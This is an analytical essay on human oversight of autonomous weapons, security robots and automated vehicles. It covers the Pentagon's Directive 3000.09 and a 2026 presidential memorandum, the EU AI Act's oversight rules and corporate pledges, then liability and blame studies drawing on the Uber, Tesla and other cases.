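| What exempt weapons may defend | Crewed bases and vehicles | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not choose new targets | No matching sentence in the exemption |
| Urgent waiver | Could not remove the legal review | Can cover all the senior review's requirements |
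| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the changes are substantial |

The first change matters less than it seems. A crewed aircraft still counts as materiel, so neither wording would have protected the crew of the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The wider exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles matters more, because it removes the senior review from a use that will grow as militaries buy more drones.

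Leaving out the sentence about lost links has a limited effect, because a weapon that chose its own target after losing contact would no longer count as semi-autonomous and would usually need the senior review. Similarly, a waiver can now remove the legal review from the senior process, but another part of the directive still requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies these weapons.

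Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised subtler changes. Tests that once had to "ensure" a weapon worked as intended now have to provide "sufficient confidence", and several references to "control" were removed. An official said the department dropped the word for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgement. The new definition of unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, although Human Rights Watch worried that it would ignore harm to bystanders.

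The last row of the table is the closest the directive comes to a rule against slippage. The military must compare a modified autonomous weapon with the version that officials approved, including its algorithms, targets and surroundings. If ten updates each enlarge the area a weapon may search by 5%, the tenth version will cover 63% more ground than the original, though each update would look minor compared only with the one before. The rule keeps the starting point fixed, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a substantial difference.

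The directive's new rules would have done little about the Predator, although Human Rights Watch suggested they could answer complaints that early armed drones had escaped review because they began as surveillance aircraft. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, and the armed Predator would not have needed senior review because its crew still chose each target. The directive guards against weaker human checks much better than it guards against the addition of new equipment, such as missiles.

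The rules also depend partly on what the military intends. The 2023 version exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. The exemption should therefore not cover a gun with a switch for autonomous fire, even if soldiers normally leave the switch off. It is less clear whether it covers a weapon whose software could choose targets but whose manual forbids it. Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

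Nobody outside the government can tell how strict the review is. In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review. Congress now gets more information, because laws passed since 2023 require the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers, and submit yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

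### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the public cannot yet tell what has changed or whether the department has finished the update privately. If it has, the defence committees in Congress should already know, because the notification law requires the department to tell them.

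The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. In Baum and Laux's terms, this requires a switch rather than a gate, so a new directive could satisfy the memorandum without requiring anyone to approve individual attacks.

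In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such accidents to turn allies against hosting American forces. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country survey on automation bias and had earlier been responsible for updating the directive at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but that Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

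The Senate's draft defence bill, as it stood in June, would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft didn't define that phrase, so passing it as worded would make the phrase harder for a future administration to delete but no clearer to commanders.

While the new directive remains unpublished, planning for the Autonomous Warfare Command has continued. The memo Vincent obtained set 4 December as the target date for sending the forces guidance on implementing it. The people preparing to use more autonomous weapons may therefore be working from rules the public hasn't seen, or from rules the president has ordered replaced.

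### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the act calls "automation bias".

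Teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced only one of their two kinds of error, so awareness is a modest remedy. Article 14 also requires makers to build oversight into the system where feasible, and another article requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even an operator who meets those requirements may not have enough time to handle 72 alerts an hour.

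For most high-risk systems, the act requires only that a person be able to intervene, but it is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's crews.

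An ordinary patrol robot may not count as high-risk under the act. The high-risk list includes face recognition, some police uses and safety components of critical infrastructure, but a robot that only detects somebody inside a fence doesn't clearly belong on it. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later adopted a military robot, that use could bring it under the act.

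These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well Article 14 works.

### Limits that companies set

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible". The pledge has no independent inspector or penalty, and competitors that hadn't signed it could still sell armed robots.

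Manufacturers also struggle to control a robot after selling it. In 2021, an art group mounted a paintball gun on a Boston Dynamics Spot and let people fire it over the internet, despite the company's objections. In 2024, Chinese soldiers exercised in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that observers identified as a model from Unitree, one of the companies that had signed. Unitree said it didn't sell to the military. The identification and the denial could both be true, since an army can buy through a dealer.

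In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of Taser-carrying drones with police. Weeks later, after the school massacre in Uvalde, the company announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days.

The board had no power to stop Axon, and its vote failed to do so, but the public resignations led the company to pause. The pause was not a ban and bound only Axon, so it didn't stop Mithril from putting pepper-spray drones in schools. Axon has stayed in the drone business and in 2023 bought Sky-Hero, whose small drones police use inside buildings.

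A supplier can also write limits into a contract. Anthropic, an American AI company, barred the Pentagon from using its models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. The limits worked in that the Pentagon had to confront them openly, but they couldn't stop it from buying a competitor's model.

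NSPM-11 now makes it harder for companies to enforce limits on how the military uses their AI. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military relies on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. There is a good military reason for this, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a missile defence system during an attack. But a company that can't withdraw its software must either trust the customer to keep to the agreed limits or go to court.

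### A spoken assurance from Washington and Beijing

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). China's account included a broader promise to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

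Two years earlier, the United States and China had both stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's commitment would cover thousands of decisions a day instead of one. It also doesn't define "involved", so a commander who approved a list of 1,000 targets at the start of the day might count as involved.

### Which limits hold best

No study has compared these safeguards on similar robots over several years. The best-known cases are the ones that attracted protesters or reporters, so a rule that worked for a decade without trouble would be easy to miss. Any ranking of the safeguards therefore depends partly on judgement about how each rule could fail.

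Leaving weapons such as pepper spray off a robot is probably the most reliable protection against accidents and mistakes by tired operators. It offers less protection against a deliberate decision to arm the robot. Dallas police turned a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon within hours, and San Francisco's police already own robot attachments that fire shotgun shells to disable bombs. Oakland's police acknowledged that they could load similar devices with live rounds. Leaving weapons off also doesn't prevent less forceful kinds of action, since a robot needs only a loudspeaker and new software to start giving people orders.

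A public vote can deal with deliberate changes. AB 481 requires approval before police use even existing equipment for a new purpose or in a new manner, which is close to a legal ban on function creep. But a vote can go the wrong way at first, as happened in San Francisco, and opponents need time to notice. The law also has gaps. It allows San Francisco's police to replace existing equipment worth up to $10 million without a new vote, and Jennifer Tu, who tracked the policies for the American Friends Service Committee, believed most departments hadn't mentioned robots.

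Expiry dates help only if they apply to the permission rather than the safeguards. San Francisco's police must have their equipment rules approved every year, so the permission is at risk if the Board of Supervisors does not act. Directive 3000.09's ten-year limit, by contrast, applies to the safeguards. The Pentagon reissued the 2012 version in 2017 with only administrative changes, and replaced it in January 2023, two months after its tenth anniversary. Reviewing the directive every year could create more opportunities to weaken it as well as to tighten it.

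Logged approvals have a different use, which is that they can show a check weakening before anyone gets hurt. A log that records only "approved" is nearly useless. If it also records how long the operator watched, what they could see, and how they handled planted false alarms, reviewers could tell whether an approval that used to take 45 seconds now takes five. There is little evidence that managers act on such records, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use them against operators instead.

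Contract terms are the weakest protection when the customer wants to break them and can find another supplier, but they may work much better when the customer wants the limit. A shopping centre that rents a patrol robot could forbid the vendor from turning on automatic warnings, adding new triggers or reducing human review without its written consent, and could make that consent lapse after a year. Neither AB 481 nor Directive 3000.09 covers a private patrol robot with no weapons, so the rental contract may be the only document that sets such limits.

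## Court cases and blame studies: who answers when a person approved the machine's warning

The victim of a bad warning can sue even if a contract between the site and its robot vendor specifies who reviews warnings. In one hypothetical case, a warehouse rents a patrol robot and pays a security contractor to monitor it. At two in the morning, the robot flags an intruder by the loading dock. A remote operator approves the alert within five seconds, and the contractor's guard tackles a man and breaks his wrist. The man works at the warehouse and had come back for his phone.

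### Whom the employee could sue

The employee can't sue the robot, because it isn't a legal person. That leaves two people and three companies. American law varies by state, but the claims would look roughly like this:

| Defendant | Possible claim | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Used force without good reason, or too much of it | Video of the tackle, the radio message, whether the man ran or fought |
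| Operator | Approved the alert carelessly | The clip as it appeared on screen, the log of those five seconds |
| Security contractor | Answers for its staff; may also have trained or staffed badly | Alerts per operator, training records, results of any planted tests |
| Site owner | Controlled how the robot was used and ignored a known problem | The contract, the alarm settings, complaints about earlier false alarms |
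| Manufacturer | Sold a defective product or gave poor warnings | False-alarm rates, sales claims, safer designs available at the time |

The contractor is the most likely to pay. An employer is normally liable for harm its staff negligently cause at work, so the injured employee wouldn't have to prove that any manager was at fault. The site owner has more protection because companies generally aren't liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Workers' compensation also pays injured employees without proof of fault, and in return usually bars them from suing their own employer for negligence. That bar wouldn't apply if the guard had tackled a lost delivery driver instead.

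The five-second approval could count against either the operator or the contractor. If the clip clearly showed a company badge, five seconds was long enough for the operator to see it. If it showed only a dark shape, more time might not have helped, and the contractor would have to explain why approving such a clip sends a guard running. A log showing that all the contractor's operators average five seconds would count more against the contractor than the operator.

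The operator's approval may help the guard less than it seems to. It gave the guard good reason to go and look, but a guard who finds a man holding a phone has better information than the operator had. In many states, a private person who arrests someone must also be right that a crime took place, whereas a police officer needs only good grounds to think so.

The manufacturer could argue that the operator's decision, not the alert, led to the injury. The employee's lawyers would reply that any maker of alert systems should expect operators to approve alerts in a hurry, and could cite decades of experiments on automation bias as evidence.

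### The responsibility gap

Even with so many possible defendants, it is possible that nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that nobody wrote or can read, and then its maker and operator no longer meet those conditions. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

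Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument in 2007 to an autonomous weapon that commits what would normally be a war crime. Its programmers can say they disclosed the risk and built the system to make its own choices. The commander can say the orders didn't determine the target. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

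The main reply is that the people who design, deploy and authorise a system remain answerable for the risks they accepted. Everyone involved could have predicted that the robot would flag employees, though nobody could have predicted that it would flag this particular man. A dog owner can likewise be negligent without knowing whom the dog will bite. Sparrow considered this reply and thought it became less fair the less a weapon's choices depended on its orders. His objection has force when a machine does something that nobody had reason to expect, but false alarms are among the most predictable things a patrol robot can produce.

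Legislators can also assign responsibility in advance. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that, in some discrimination cases, divides fault between an automated system's developer and the organisation using it.

The reply works better for compensation than for punishment, because criminal law usually requires proof that a particular defendant behaved badly enough to deserve a conviction. If ten employees each make a slightly careless decision about a robot, each decision may fall short of a crime.

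### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different failure from a responsibility gap, which leaves nobody responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls wrongly on a human operator who had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology. The warehouse would have a moral crumple zone if the contractor gave its operators so many alerts that nobody could spend more than five seconds on each, then fired the operator for a five-second approval.

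Elish's leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. They had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generators, and managers had let a recurring filter problem continue. Early headlines blamed human error.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer's software. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design. Elish studied public perceptions rather than legal liability, so court cases are a separate test of the idea.

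### Uber's safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. This is the early rush to judgement that Elish describes.

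The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a much fuller account. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, each time without using her earlier positions. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, in case the alarm was false, and to rely on the driver. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

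Vasquez was streaming a video throughout the trip and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to prevent. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, Fortune (2019) reported. Uber also trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, although its software couldn't account for them.

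Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez differently. In March 2019 a county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office had reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with the company. She gave no reasons in her one-page letter. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The defence argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

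Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a real chance to prevent the death and gave it up. The stronger complaint is that she alone faced criminal punishment for a failure that Uber had contributed to. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), but because of that settlement and Vasquez's plea, no jury compared the driver's share of the fault with the company's.

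The warehouse employee would start with less information than Herzberg's family had. No agency routinely investigates injuries that follow a security robot's alert, so he would need a lawsuit to get the logs. (Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil damages cases, but they still show lawyers where to look.)

### The verdict against Tesla

A Florida jury compared a driver's fault with a manufacturer's. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo with Autopilot on, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

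In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. Tesla owed $42.6 million, its share of about $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. According to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), the company had turned down a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what it owed after the trial.

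The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also used Tesla's advertising. A 2016 company video included the line "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", and Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge mentioned it in the pretrial opinion. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, believes that such marketing evidence helped produce the large punitive award.

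Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would put the punitive damages at about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending over the summer, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

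Tesla's supporters make their best case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when it was made, and the brief says that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash. Braking for objects outside the lane might also have caused other crashes by making cars stop for hazards that weren't there. The brief warns that companies will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't address the claim that Tesla encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot too much.

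A security robot's maker could face similar questions, such as why the system accepted an approval after one second, or why it kept sending alerts to an operator who had stopped opening the video. Sales claims that the software can take over the work of human monitors could also become evidence. If Tesla wins its appeal, the reason may not help a robot maker much, because McGee overrode the car's braking by pressing the accelerator, whereas the warehouse operator did what the machine suggested.

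### Why driving law only partly fits

Traffic law requires drivers to watch the road, which they can see for themselves through the windscreen. An operator reviewing alerts usually sees only the clip the software selected, and no licence or statute defines how carefully to look. In both car cases, the driver failed to stop a machine that was already moving, whereas the warehouse robot touched nobody. A guard mistook the man for an intruder and deliberately injured him, so the law on assault and self-defence matters as well as the law on carelessness.

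Police officers come under different rules, set out by the Supreme Court in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Judges compare what an officer did with what a reasonable officer would have done on the scene with the same information. They consider how serious the suspected crime was and whether the person posed an immediate threat, resisted or fled. An officer's belief can be wrong as long as it was reasonable. In the case itself, Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop during an insulin reaction, and an officer wrongly suspected a theft. Graham suffered a broken foot, and a jury later found for the officers.

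Stanley (2016) of the ACLU explains in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* that using a robot to deliver force doesn't generally change this test. But it can change how the test applies. An officer steering a robot from another room isn't in danger, so they would normally have to show a threat to somebody else. They may also see the scene less clearly than an officer standing there.

It is unclear when an officer may rely on a belief from a machine. In the Baltimore County false alarm, the officers heard only about a suspicious person with a weapon. Judged on what they knew, they may have acted reasonably, even though reviewers had already cancelled the alert. The student would then have a stronger complaint against whoever passed on the report than against the officers who pointed the guns. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) requires judges to consider the events leading up to the use of force as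 well as the final moment, but that doesn't make officers responsible for facts nobody told them.

In 2009 a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's licence plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. Officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop and the force unreasonable, partly because the officer who stopped her could have read the plate himself. An officer sent by an alert to look for a gun has no equally safe way to check it.

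*Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-sniffing dog, favours the police more. The Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has done well in controlled tests, though the defendant may challenge the dog's reliability. If judges treated gun-detection software the same way, a vendor could point to a good laboratory score even if 99 of every 100 alerts in schools were false. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on force that followed an AI weapon alert or a patrol robot's warning.

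These constitutional rules generally don't apply to private guards unless they are acting for the police. The warehouse employee would have to rely on state law and couldn't bring a civil rights claim like Green's.

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments show that people blame the human heavily when a human and a machine share control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave each of 250 people one of five stories in which a car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed, and the car crashed. The stories differed in whether the driver had been paying attention, distracted briefly or distracted for longer, and in whether a distracted driver had chosen to do something else or had just let their mind wander.

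Participants then rated responsibility on a 100-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, the car scored about 65 points below the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points below. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but didn't shift any blame to the car or its maker. They also blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. Beckers and colleagues think the public underestimates how hard it is to supervise automation.

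However, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes caused by either a human driver or a machine, and blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. The studies are consistent if people blame a machine that acts alone but blame the human when one is involved, although the stories and questions differed too much to be sure.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company running the system and the AI itself. At first, 36% of the jurors blamed the AI. The jurors then learned that an AI system can't be legally at fault, and divided the blame again. In 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the measure used, some of the blame first given to the AI went to the user or the victim instead of the company.

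In the warehouse, a juror might shift ten percentage points of fault from the robot to the employee for being there at two in the morning. If the injury is worth $100,000, that would cost him $10,000 in a negligence case in most states. In the few states, including Maryland, that still deny damages to victims who are even slightly at fault, he would get nothing. The mock jurors worked alone and judged cases about chatbots and similar tools, so a real jury deliberating together about a robot might decide differently. Nguyen and colleagues found that telling jurors how fault affects damages rarely changed their verdicts enough to alter who could recover.

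In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed a human user less when the story also included the system's developer, while their view of the AI hardly changed. The warehouse operator might therefore be blamed less in a trial that included the manufacturer than in a disciplinary meeting that didn't mention it.

### How fear of blame changes decisions

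An operator who fears blame for ignoring a real intruder has a reason to approve every alert. Suppose ignoring a real intruder would cost the operator a $40,000 job, while approving a false alert would bring only a reprimand that the operator would pay $200 to avoid. By the threshold rule, the operator should then approve any alert with more than a 0.5% chance of being real. In the earlier base-rate example, about 99 in 100 alerts are false, but the average alert still passes that test. Approving it is rational for the operator, even though the guard and the employee bear the consequences when it is false.

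An experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues suggests that observers sometimes encourage this. Participants read about a drone strike that could stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, they blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The participants were judging someone else's decision, though, and operators may not anticipate that blame. Fear of missing a gunman evidently didn't make Baltimore County's reviewers approve everything, since they quickly cancelled the false gun alert and very few of the district's other alerts required a call to the police.

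Companies have a different reason to worry about blame, which encourages them to keep a person in the process, even one who does very little. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company can try to avoid the duties that come with them by having an employee approve what the software decides. Wilson and colleagues show that this incentive exists, but not how many companies act on it. The EU's top court made the tactic riskier in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

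The Florida verdict gives mixed evidence on whether a human driver protects the manufacturer from liability. The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the blame, which cut the compensation Tesla owed by $86 million, but it still awarded punitive damages against the company of more than twice that amount. An operator who approves 998 of every 1,000 alerts within five seconds may be useful in a security firm's advertisements but could hurt the firm in court once the employee's lawyers obtain the approval log.
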